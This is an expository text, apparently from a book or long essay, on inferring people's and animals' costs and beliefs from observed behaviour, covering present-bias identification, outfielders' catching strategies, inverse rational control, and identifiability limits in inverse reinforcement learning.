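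Abbring and Daljord give an example with three measurements, each equal to the sum of the same two unknown numbers. There are more equations than unknowns, and almost any three measurements would disagree, leaving no solution. But if the model is true, the measurements are all equal, say to 5, and infinitely many pairs of numbers fit. In a second example, two measurements each equal a single unknown, so the data always determine it. Fang and Wang's argument applies equally to both examples, so it cannot establish whether the data determine the unknowns in their own model. Abbring and Daljord conclude that the claim is empty rather than false, and that its proof is incorrect and incomplete.

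Abbring and Daljord's objection invalidates Fang and Wang's proof that the data determine the estimates, but does not show that the estimates are wrong. In later work with Iskhakov, they thought the mammography model might be identified after all. They also defended Chan's study of welfare recipients, which had built on Fang and Wang's reasoning.

### Separating present bias from impatience

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov partly solve this problem for sophisticated agents. They use the observed choice probabilities to write the long-run value V in terms of only β, γ and the data. Each pair of situations with the same immediate reward then gives one polynomial equation in β and γ. Two such equations generally have finitely many solutions, at most J² with J states. For a problem with 90 states, like Zurcher's, the bound is 8,100 pairs of β and γ, though the actual number may be far smaller.

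Even when only one pair of β and γ fits, the data may barely distinguish it from others. A choice between this period and the next reveals only the product βγ. To separate β from γ, an analyst needs at least three periods, because γ alone governs how today's self weighs the second period against the third. Today's self doesn't choose between those two periods, so the analyst has to infer the weighting from how much today's choices depend on what later selves will do.

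In a simulation, Abbring and his coauthors set β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 and drew 100 data sets of a million people each. The estimates of β and γ were spread out along the curve βγ = 0.4, but the estimates of their product were much more precise. When they fitted an ordinary discount factor to data from the same model, they got 0.40. An analyst who did this with data on real people would think them extremely impatient and would find no sign of bias.

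This could also happen with real purchases. The same paper describes an earlier study of households' margarine purchases that assumed ordinary discounting and estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. At that rate, a benefit four weeks away would count as about 3 per cent of one today. Present bias could also produce such a low estimate, and Abbring and his coauthors estimated β and γ on the same data. But the text posted in 2025 omits those results because Abbring and Iskhakov could no longer access the data and did not have clearance to publish them.

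Other papers obtain stronger results from stronger assumptions. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) shows that changes in choice probabilities over time can determine β, γ and the utilities exactly for sophisticated agents in a problem with a last period. *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) covers both sophisticated and naive agents when one of the actions ends the problem, as the one-off screening does. Its results assume that the utilities stay the same over time. This excludes the main rival explanation for the woman's reversal, that she cancels because the appointment has become more burdensome.

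Identification is harder when agents foresee only part of their bias, as the women in Fang and Wang's study may. In 2019 Abbring and Daljord called identification in this case an open question. Mahajan and colleagues, who studied the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets, have since solved the problem for a three-period model under particular restrictions.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov suggest looking for the reversals directly, as experimenters do. In a classic example from the economist Richard Thaler, many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Wanting a commitment, such as the deposit on the screening appointment, is also evidence that people expect to change their minds.

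Experiments have not settled how common present bias is. Most offer money, and several recent ones found no present bias for it. But people can borrow or draw on savings, so when they choose to be paid may differ from when they want to spend. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020) therefore tested each of 697 low-income high school students in China with both money and food, and found strong present bias for both. The two biases were only moderately correlated across students, so one β may not describe a person in every setting. The students' choices about money nevertheless predicted their behaviour outside the experiment better than their choices about food did.

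## Catching a ball and steering to a hidden target

A baseball outfielder has only a few seconds to reach a fly ball. As in tennis, the aim is clear and discounting hardly matters. Some researchers think he predicts where the ball will land and plans a run to that spot, while others think he follows a simple rule and predicts nothing. The dispute is about whether he computes a good policy or only behaves as if he did. Experimenters can study it by changing how the ball flies.

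*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes both positions. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue that the world is too complex for a fielder to predict the ball's path, because he would have to allow for air resistance, wind and spin. Gigerenzer suggests that he instead looks at the ball and runs at whatever speed keeps his angle of gaze the same. In support of prediction, other researchers have found that people anticipate where a bouncing tennis ball will hit the floor, and that they seem to use knowledge of gravity to time their catches.

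### The geometry of the rule

Let h be the ball's height above the fielder's eyes, d its horizontal distance from him and α the angle at which he looks up, so that tan α = h/d. If he keeps α constant, d shrinks in proportion to h, and the ball reaches him just as it falls to eye level. This works only once the ball is falling, because while it is rising he would have to back away from it.

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed a rule that covers the whole flight. Without air resistance, a ball that stays up for T seconds has height h = ½gt(T − t) at time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it travels horizontally at speed v towards a fielder standing where it will land, then d = v(T − t), and therefore

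tan α = gt / (2v)

So tan α rises at a constant rate if the fielder is in the right place. The table gives tan α for a ball that travels 30 metres in 3 seconds.

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ball will land | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 5 metres too far back | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 5 metres too far forward | 0.65 | 1.96 |

If the rise is slowing, the fielder should run forward, and if it is speeding up, he should run back. Psychologists call this *optical acceleration cancellation*, because tan α is proportional to the height of the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen in front of him.

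The rule also works while he is running. Suppose he keeps tan α equal to kt for some constant k. Then d = h/(kt) = g(T − t)/(2k), which reaches zero when the ball comes down. He doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its landing point or the strength of gravity. As *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* puts it, he only has to move in a particular way relative to the ball's current motion.

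For balls hit to one side, he needs an additional rule. He might run so that he keeps seeing the ball in the same compass direction, or so that its image traces a straight line, a rule called the *linear optical trajectory*.

### Balls that break the laws of physics

*Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* lists several studies in which catchers adjusted their running speed so that optical acceleration stayed close to zero. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) report that fielders do this even for pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolic. But a fielder who predicted the landing point might run in much the same way.

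Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, therefore changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players ran freely around a room forty feet square, wearing headsets that showed a ball on a physically impossible path (*How to Catch a Fly Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010). Their movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation, but not the linear optical trajectory or a predicted landing point. Warren told Brown University (2010) that this contradicts the popular view that people carry a model of the world's physical laws in their heads. However, a fielder who kept revising his prediction would also respond to a change in mid-flight, so the result counts most clearly against the idea that fielders decide early where to run.

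A different test is to make gravity 10 per cent weaker but have the ball land in the same place after the same time. Its height, and therefore tan α, is then 10 per cent lower at every moment. A run that kept tan α rising steadily under normal gravity still does so, and a fielder who follows Chapman's rule has no reason to run differently. But a fielder who predicts the landing point using normal gravity will be wrong at first. If the ball travels 40 metres in 3.5 seconds, he will expect from its initial upward speed that it will land after 3.15 seconds, 4 metres short of where it actually lands.

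Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, ran this experiment in virtual reality and analysed data from eleven people. They set gravity and the size of the ball at 90, 100 or 110 per cent of normal. The participants' paths, speeds and timing fitted a model in which fielders combine what they see with the normal values of gravity and ball size, and keep updating their prediction as they run.

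This is good evidence that people can use gravity to guide a catch, but the task may have encouraged them to predict. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to press a button when they thought it was back at eye level. The ball also landed only 3 metres from where they started, while an outfielder often has to run much further.

### Catching as optimal control

Belousov and colleagues asked what an optimal fielder would do. In most of the control problems so far, the agent knew the current state. A fielder sees the ball imperfectly, and not at all when he looks away, so the state is only *partly observed*. He has to act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything he has seen and done.

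In their model, the state contains the positions and velocities of the ball and the fielder, and the direction of the fielder's gaze. He chooses how hard to push off and how fast to turn his gaze. He sees the ball less accurately when it is far away or at the edge of his view, and he can accelerate harder towards the point he is looking at than away from it. Belousov and colleagues set these limits using Usain Bolt's sprints and world records for running backwards. The cost has four parts:

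- the expected distance between fielder and ball at the end
- his uncertainty at the end
- his uncertainty along the way
- the energy he uses

The simulated fielder plans his movements for the rest of the ball's flight, makes the first one, then looks again and makes a new plan. While planning, he assumes that his future observations will be the most likely ones, so his policy is only approximately optimal.

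Belousov and colleagues first simulated an existing experiment in which a ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and landed about 6 metres from the catcher. The simulated catcher watched the ball throughout, tan α rose steadily, and the direction of the ball from him stayed within 5 degrees. His run fitted all four rules they tested about as closely as real people's runs do, even when they doubled every distance.

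They then sent the ball over his head, so far that he could not reach it in time by running backwards or sideways. He turned his back on it, sprinted, and looked for it again near the landing point. None of the rules described this run, even after he had turned round. Good outfielders do the same with long hits.

So the fielder's behaviour depends on whether he can reach the ball while facing it. When he can't, it also depends on two ratios. One compares how unpredictable the ball's flight is with how inaccurately he sees it. The other compares his reaction time with the duration of the flight. The table shows what the simulated fielder does when he can't reach the ball while watching it the whole time.

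| | Short reaction time for the flight | Long reaction time for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable flight | Turns to the ball as soon as he can and tracks it to the end | Runs straight to the predicted spot |
| Unpredictable flight | Alternates between looking and running | Misses the ball |

When a player can reach an unpredictable ball while facing it, he watches it and reacts, because a long-range prediction would be little better than a guess. An outfielder with 3 seconds to act can almost ignore a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, but the delay matters to a catcher behind the plate, who has only a fraction of a second.

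### What the match proves

The simulated fielder makes predictions at every step, even when his run fits Chapman's rule perfectly. A fielder who knew only the rule would run the same way, so we can't tell from a run that fits the rule whether the runner is predicting and planning or only following the rule. Belousov and colleagues conclude that apparent rules of thumb are really solutions to a control problem. This is true of the policy and helps explain why the rule is a good one, but it does not show how a real fielder arrives at it.

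The match also depends on the chosen cost function. In the simulation, it penalises uncertainty throughout the flight, which gives the fielder an extra reason to watch the ball. It also penalises energy use, which gives him a reason to spread his effort and arrive just in time. A fielder who didn't mind the effort could sprint to the landing point and wait there. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* cites researchers who claimed that the great outfielder Willie Mays did this.

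A fielder is unlikely to compute the exact optimum, since he only partly observes his state. Lassak (2020), in *Fast Decision-Making Under Time and Resource Constraints*, made an approximate method faster, but it still took too long to guide a fielder during the ball's flight. He also notes that no proposed rule has reproduced everything people do when fielding, particularly their ability to predict.

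To separate the two accounts, experimenters need conditions in which the rule and the plan lead to different runs. They can change gravity, or hide the ball for part of its flight so that a fielder who relies only on its current image has nothing to respond to. The simulation also suggests a test that doesn't alter the ball's image. If most balls in a session swerve unpredictably, a planner should look more often, even at a ball that flies normally, while a fielder with a fixed rule would treat that ball the same way in any session.

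Defenders of the rule could add another for long hits, such as turning and sprinting when the image accelerates too fast, but they would still have to explain how the fielder knows when and where to look for the ball again. People can also judge whether a ball is within reach, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that they do not use optical acceleration cancellation to do so. So even if Chapman's rule guides the run, fielders seem to need something else to decide whether to attempt the catch.

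### Beliefs in the Bellman equation

In another task, the subject cannot see the target while moving. A "firefly" appears briefly on the ground in a virtual landscape, and a person or monkey uses a joystick to steer to the remembered spot, earning a reward for stopping close enough. The moving texture of the ground shows how fast the subject is travelling and turning, but there are no landmarks, so the subject has to add up its own movements to work out where the target is now.

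The true state cannot guide the subject's choice, because the subject doesn't know it. The Bellman equation still applies if the belief takes its place. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, write the value of taking action a with belief b as

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) max Q(b′, a′)

The first sum is the expected reward now, averaged over the states the agent thinks possible. The second is over the observations o that it might make next, and the maximum is over its next action a′. Each observation leads to a new belief:

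b′(s′) is proportional to P(o | s′, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

To update its belief, the agent works out how likely each next state is, then gives more weight to the states that make its observation likely. The new belief depends only on the old one, the action and the observation, so the belief can itself serve as a state. An action, such as a fielder's glance over his shoulder, can be worth taking just for the information it brings.

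Wu and colleagues use the example of an animal that looks for food in two boxes. In each period, food appears in an empty box with probability 0.15 and disappears from a full one with probability 0.05. An animal that knows this and has just emptied a box should believe that the box is full with probability 0.15 after one period, 0.27 after two and 0.37 after three. If the animal instead thinks the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, its beliefs are 0.20, 0.34 and 0.44.

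Suppose food is worth 1, opening the box carries a penalty of 0.3, and, for simplicity, the animal ignores the future. It opens the box after two periods, when its belief that there is food inside first exceeds 0.3. With correct beliefs, it would have waited for three periods. An observer who assumes its beliefs are correct will conclude that the penalty is between 0.15 and 0.27.

More varied data can correct this mistake. After a long wait, the correct belief settles at 0.75 and the animal's at 0.67. If the box then shows a colour that is six times as likely when it is empty, these beliefs fall to 0.33 and 0.25. An animal with correct beliefs and a cost below 0.27 would open the box, but this animal doesn't. The observer now has to consider that the animal's beliefs are wrong.

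### Fitting beliefs and costs together

*Inverse rational control* infers a subject's beliefs and costs together. It assumes that the subject's policy is optimal for its own internal model of the task, which may be mistaken. Its proponents call such a subject rational but not optimal. In the tennis study, Anderson and colleagues took the server's goal as given and inferred beliefs from the serves, but here the costs are also unknown.

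Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, applied the method to the firefly task. They distinguish the true parameters of the task, which determine what happens, from the subject's internal parameters, which determine what it believes and wants. One internal parameter, for example, is how far the subject thinks the joystick turns it. The fitting works as follows:

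1. Train a neural network to find a good policy for every combination of internal parameters in a chosen range.
2. Pick trial values of these parameters.
3. Simulate what the subject might have seen along its actual path, and work out the beliefs it would have formed.
4. Use the network to find how probable its actual movements were, given those beliefs.
5. Adjust the parameters to make the observations and movements more probable, and go back to step 3.

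Rust had to solve Zurcher's problem again for each cost he tried, whereas Kwon and colleagues train their network once for the whole range. They need step 3 because nobody can record what the subject saw. The experimenter knows where the subject was but not how accurately it perceived its own movement.

They tested the method on simulated subjects, using 500 fireflies, and the estimates closely matched the true internal parameters. But they had built these subjects to be rational in the sense the method assumes, and they fixed the discount factor at 0.99 instead of inferring it. In an earlier version of the work, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) acknowledged that inferring both rewards and beliefs about how the world works is generally an ill-posed problem, solvable only if the model is constrained enough. They also noted that a good fit to real data would not show that the subject belongs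 to the assumed class.

Wu and colleagues' simulated animal shows how beliefs and costs can trade off. They recovered both approximately from 5,000 periods of its behaviour. The fitted animal was more optimistic about finding food than the simulated one, but it also had a higher cost of opening a box. These errors partly cancelled, so the fitted animal opened boxes and moved between them about as often as the original.

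### Monkeys and people

Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, applied the method to real monkeys. According to the fitted model, the monkeys changed how much they relied on their senses when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and they valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. A monkey might instead avoid targets to the side because turning is harder, so the second finding depends on how well the model separates rewards from the effort of moving.

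*Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 autistic people with 25 others. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. The fitted models suggest that they underestimated how fast they were turning and that moving the joystick carried a smaller penalty for them. Someone who underestimates a turn will keep turning for too long, which would explain the curves without assuming that they wanted a longer route.

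No single parameter clearly distinguished the two groups, since the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. The groups separated better when Chen and colleagues combined the parameters, with beliefs about turning contributing most. But with at least eight parameters and only 39 people, some combination may separate the two groups partly by chance. Chen and colleagues do not report testing their combination on new participants.

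Experimenters can make the internal model matter more by removing sensory information. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* describes a version of the task for macaques in which the ground has 50 times less texture. The animals must then rely much more on what they have learnt about how the joystick moves them. If a monkey is mistaken about how the joystick moves it, its errors should grow in this condition, whereas the effect of disliking some targets should stay about the same.

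### When moving adds noise

Inverse control also applies to simple movements, such as reaching for a cup. The analysis starts from Kalman's linear problem, but strong muscle commands produce more variable movements than weak ones, and this changes the best policy.

The helmsman's problem shows why. The gusts had no effect on how strongly he should steer, because he could not influence them. Suppose each correction also has a random error, with a standard deviation half as large as the correction. A large correction then adds more uncertainty than a small one, so the error acts like an extra penalty on effort. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.39, the optimal gain falls from 0.60 to 0.56. An observer who didn't know about the error would infer q = 0.30 and underestimate how much the helmsman minds being off course by more than a fifth.

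Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, developed a method that allows for this kind of noise. They simulated an arm reaching for a target, with costs for effort and for still moving or accelerating at the end. Their method inferred these costs with an average error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. A method that ignored the noise's dependence on the command had an error of 1.77, or 0.70 when they gave it the correct average amount of noise.

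They also fitted the model to a rhesus monkey's reaches, using only recordings of its hand position, and it produced very similar movements. Such costs could therefore explain the reaches, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so they could not check the estimates. Schultheis and colleagues had also treated the amount of noise as known and inferred only the costs.

### Poor sight or saved effort

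Someone who sees badly may move as if they had unusual preferences. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent crossing a room lit on one side. The agent can judge its position well only near the light. It goes towards the light first, even though this takes it away from its target, and then turns back. It may need the light to find out where it is, or it may like being there.

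Straub and colleagues simulated 100 journeys by an agent that had no preference for light. Their method, which tracks what the agent could have believed at each moment, correctly attributed the detour to poor sight. A maximum-entropy method that did not model beliefs identified the right target but inferred a preference for the lit side of the room. Someone using that result to predict the agent's behaviour with all the lights on would expect a detour it no longer needed.

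They also tested both methods on four other tasks with a partly observed state. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true parameter.

| Task | With beliefs | Without beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 11 | 93 |
| Walking to a target | 31 | 199 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12 | 221 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41 | 382 |

All the data came from simulated agents of the kind the method assumes. The method approximates each belief by a single bell curve, so Straub and colleagues expect it to do badly when an agent thinks two quite different possibilities are likely, such as a target being on the left or on the right.

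The effect of expectations is just as easy to confuse with saving effort. Suppose a person reaches 9 centimetres for a target that is 10 centimetres away. She may see it accurately and stop short to save effort. Or she may see it poorly, expect targets to be about 8 centimetres away, and give equal weight to what she sees and what she expects. If the experimenter makes the target clearer, so that she gives 90 per cent of the weight to what she sees, she should reach 9.8 centimetres if her expectation made her stop short, but still 9 if she was saving effort.

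In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) reanalysed a range of published experiments on visually guided actions and found that data with several levels of perceptual uncertainty can resolve this ambiguity. In most tasks, people's expectations agreed well with where the targets were. Asymmetric costs, which penalise an error in one direction more than the same error in the other, always fitted people's behaviour better than the quadratic cost that researchers usually assume. Most of these asymmetric costs included a cost of effort. An observer who assumed quadratic costs could therefore mistake a deliberate bias for a false belief about the target.

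## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

In several of these cases, more than one explanation fitted the data. Longer records and better experiments can remove only some of that ambiguity. Even if an observer has watched someone long enough to know exactly what he does in every state, how much this reveals about his costs depends on what the observer assumes about his *planner*, the procedure, good or bad, that turns his costs into a policy.

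### Different rewards, same optimal policy

Suppose first that the agent really does maximise expected discounted reward. Let h be any function that gives each state a number, and add to the reward in each period

γ E[ h(s′) ] − h(s)

where E averages over the possible next states. This change is called *potential shaping*. In the discounted total, the first period adds −h(s₀) + γh(s₁) on average, the next adds −γh(s₁) + γ²h(s₂), and so on. Every term except −h(s₀) cancels against one from a neighbouring period. The value of every policy from s₀ therefore changes by −h(s₀). Since this change is the same for all policies, the best policy is still the best.

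For the owner of the worn machine, let h be 0 for a good machine and −5 for a worn one. Converting the change back into costs gives a second owner with very different expenses.

| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Running a good machine for one period | 0 | 0.90 |
| Keeping a worn machine for one period | 2 | 1.50 |
| Replacing a worn machine | 6 | 1 |
| Lowest cost-to-go, good machine | 9.15 | 9.15 |
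| Lowest cost-to-go, worn machine | 14.24 | 9.24 |

Both owners always replace a worn machine, and both would lose 0.58 by keeping it one more period, so nothing they do with these machines can show which costs each owner has.

But the two owners would behave differently from each other if machines wore out faster. If good machines wear out with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, then starting from the worn state, always replacing costs the first owner 22.8 and always keeping costs him 20, so he stops replacing. The same policies cost the second owner 9.4 and 15, so he continues to replace. An observer who had assumed the wrong costs would have predicted all the old behaviour correctly but not the new behaviour.

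The second owner's 0.90 is 0.2 × 4.5, so it depends on the old odds. If he pays 4.5 each time a machine wears out, his average cost for a good machine rises to 2.25 when the odds change, and he stops replacing too. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never affects the optimal policy, whatever the transition odds, if the added reward depends in this way on the state that actually follows. To predict what the second owner will do, an observer therefore has to know what he pays for as well as how much he pays on average.

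### What a second environment adds

An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best, not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore study agents that follow a softmax policy like Zurcher's, whose choice frequencies also show how far apart the action values are. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula and rearranging gives

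r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function. For each choice of V, exactly one reward produces both V and the observed policy.

Counting also shows why observed choices don't determine the rewards. A problem like Zurcher's, with 90 mileage steps and two actions, has 180 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 90 independent probabilities, so 90 numbers remain free, one for the value V at each mileage step. Researchers commonly set one action's reward to zero in every state, which amounts to choosing a particular V. This makes the answer unique, but the observed choices give no reason to believe it.

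A second environment can supply the missing information. Suppose the observer sees the same agent, with the same rewards, under two sets of transition odds or two discount factors. If two different rewards both fit all the behaviour, their difference must be a shaping term in each environment:

w(s) − γ E[ w(s′) ] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[ w̃(s′) ] for every state and action

The tildes mark the second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that if this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant, the two rewards differ only by a constant. Adding a constant to every reward never changes what the agent does, so its choices cannot determine that constant.

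For the machine, wear rates of 0.2 and 0.5 are enough. The equation for keeping a worn machine makes w and w̃ equal in the worn state, and the equation for replacing it then makes them equal in the good state. The equation for running a good machine can then hold only if w has the same value in both states. If both owners face random shocks with σ = 1, each replaces a worn machine in 52 per cent of periods at a wear rate of 0.2. At 0.5, the first owner does so in 24 per cent and the second in 55 per cent.

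The environments must differ enough for the two owners' replacement rates to be told apart. With wear rates of 0.20 and 0.21, the owners' replacement rates in the second environment would be only 1.3 percentage points apart, so detecting the difference would take thousands of observations. The observer must also know σ, the discount factors and the owners' beliefs. Data from two wear rates can't test any of these assumptions, because they give only two replacement frequencies from which to estimate two unknown costs, but data from a third wear rate could contradict the model.

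Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Rawat and Rust explain that machine-learning researchers mostly infer rewards to train agents from expert demonstrations, while economists mostly want to forecast the effects of new policies. Any reward that fits the behaviour is good enough to train an agent for the same circumstances.

### Any reward fits any policy

Now suppose the observer doesn't know how the agent plans. The agent might be short-sighted, forgetful or perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. They prove that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner that turns R into π.

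The proof takes one line. Let the planner return π whatever reward it receives. Then it returns π for R.

Even perfect knowledge of someone's policy rules out no reward unless the observer assumes something about that person's planner. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can specify separately what they do in each one, and this makes the problem worse than the one Cao and colleagues solved.

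It may look like a mathematical trick, since nobody would propose such a planner for a real person. But more ordinary explanations of the same behaviour can also disagree completely about what someone wants. Here are four accounts of an owner who always replaces his worn machine:

- He plans ahead with γ = 0.9, and a replacement costs him 6.
- He ignores the future, and a replacement costs him 0.5 because head office pays the rest.
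- He replaces worn machines out of habit, whatever it costs.
- He wants high bills and gains 2 from each repair and 6 from each replacement, but he plans so perversely that he always chooses the policy that is worst for him.

The last account reverses both the planner and the sign of every cost in the first, so the two reversals cancel. An observer can try to tell the accounts apart by raising the price, assuming that each owner's share rises in proportion.

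| Account | Current price | Price doubled | Price eight times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | replaces | keeps | keeps |
| Ignores the future | replaces | replaces | keeps |
| Habit | replaces | replaces | replaces |
| Signs reversed | replaces | keeps | keeps |

Doubling the price distinguishes the owner who plans ahead from the short-sighted and habitual owners. The short-sighted owner now pays 1, still less than the 2 he would spend on repairs. Distinguishing him from the habitual owner takes a larger increase.

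The first and last accounts predict the same action in every possible situation, so no price can distinguish them. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants a forecast, but it matters to someone who wants to help the owner, because a subsidy for new machines benefits him in the first account and harms him in the last. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does without knowing the reward, there is some reward under which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

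The same difficulty arises when someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. He may have wanted the product, or the advertisement may have led him to act against his own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann propose calling it manipulation when someone is put in a situation where his choices serve his reward badly, but an observer must already know the reward to apply this definition.

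### Why simplicity does not help

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists constantly face many theories that fit the same data, and a preference for simple ones usually helps. The usual formal measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference fails here, in three steps:

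1. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can be used to compute it, by running the planner on the reward. This takes only a few extra lines, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to become a planner that ignores its reward and returns that policy. The reward can be zero everywhere.
3. The habit account is therefore about as simple as any account can be.

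The account with reversed signs is also nearly as simple as the original, since it adds only two minus signs.

A preference for short programs can favour one that plans, but it cannot show which part of the program represents what the owner wants. "He minimises his costs" is often much simpler than a list of what he does at every price and wear rate. When it is, the shortest program for his policy may be one that solves the Bellman equation for certain costs. But someone defending the habit account can still treat that whole program as the planner and say that the owner wants nothing.

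Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is considerably more complex than these degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to state the size of each such bias.

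Their argument depends on the programming language, because a language could be designed in which the true account has the shortest program. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This leaves a gap in the argument, but it is hard to see how someone could choose a language that favours the true account without already knowing which account is true.

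Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. If we count running time as well as length, the habit account still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. If we look for the simplest reward, we get a reward of zero. If we look for the simplest planner, we get an agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, where the reward is 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.

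### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they are partly about what counts as reasonable. One such assumption, that business owners generally dislike high bills, is enough to rule out the account with reversed signs.

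The assumptions people use to interpret behaviour can vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So an analyst who relies on ordinary judgements of what is reasonable should say whose judgements they are.

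Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) make the choice explicit in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. The analyst fixes some parts of the planner as a standard and infers the rest from behaviour. For example, the analyst could fix the owner's costs and discount factor and infer how optimistic he is about new machines. The result describes how he departs from the chosen standard, but doesn't show that the standard describes what he wants.

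Analysts can also build in known biases, as Evans and colleagues did with inconsistent discounting. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes similar work by Singh and colleagues on risk aversion. The evidence for a bias usually comes from experiments in which the researcher thinks it is obvious what people want, such as more money. That is also a normative assumption, but it is more secure in a simple experiment than in a complicated decision about a machine.

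Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann thought it promising to start with a softmax planner and let it adapt to a person's systematic mistakes. The starting point then partly serves as a normative assumption, because it favours planners that are close to rational.

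Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help show what he wants when his choices alone cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may have the exact opposite aim in this hand, to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that he will.

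Reading the procedure in her head would show us what she wants only if we could tell which part of it represents her chance of winning. If the procedure estimates that chance from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below one half, she wants him to win. In a computer program, variable names may help us identify the estimate, but a brain has no such labels.

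We could also ask the planner. Rust did something like this when he asked Zurcher which replacement curve looked most like his own behaviour. But an answer is also behaviour, and a perverse enough planner could give any answer. The answer is evidence only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about such things. For a maintenance manager with no reason to lie, this is a much weaker assumption than supposing he solves a Bellman equation.

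### When the planner is nearly right

In practice, an analyst assumes a particular planner and hopes it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model and work out which errors in it are harmless, given unlimited data.

They consider three common models of the agent. In one, it always acts optimally. In the other two, it follows a softmax policy, based either on the optimal action values Q\* or on action values that account for its own later randomness, as in the maximum-entropy model. They also judge the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order as the true reward.

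| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Softmax on Q\* | Any, if the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong noise level, and others that are hard to describe | A wrong noise level |

As with Zurcher's costs, assuming the wrong noise level changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, unless the analyst has already used outside information to fix one of them, such as the repair cost of 2.

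The middle row is the most encouraging because an analyst who assumes softmax choice on Q\* will find the right optimal policy even if the actual choice frequencies follow a quite different formula, as long as the best action is the most common one in every state. But people with systematic biases may not meet this condition. For example, the woman who postpones her screening every year never takes the action she wants her future self to take.

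These results require the correct discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that an error in either can give the wrong optimal policies, but they expected a small error to have only a limited effect. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that the effect of a small error is not guaranteed to be limited.

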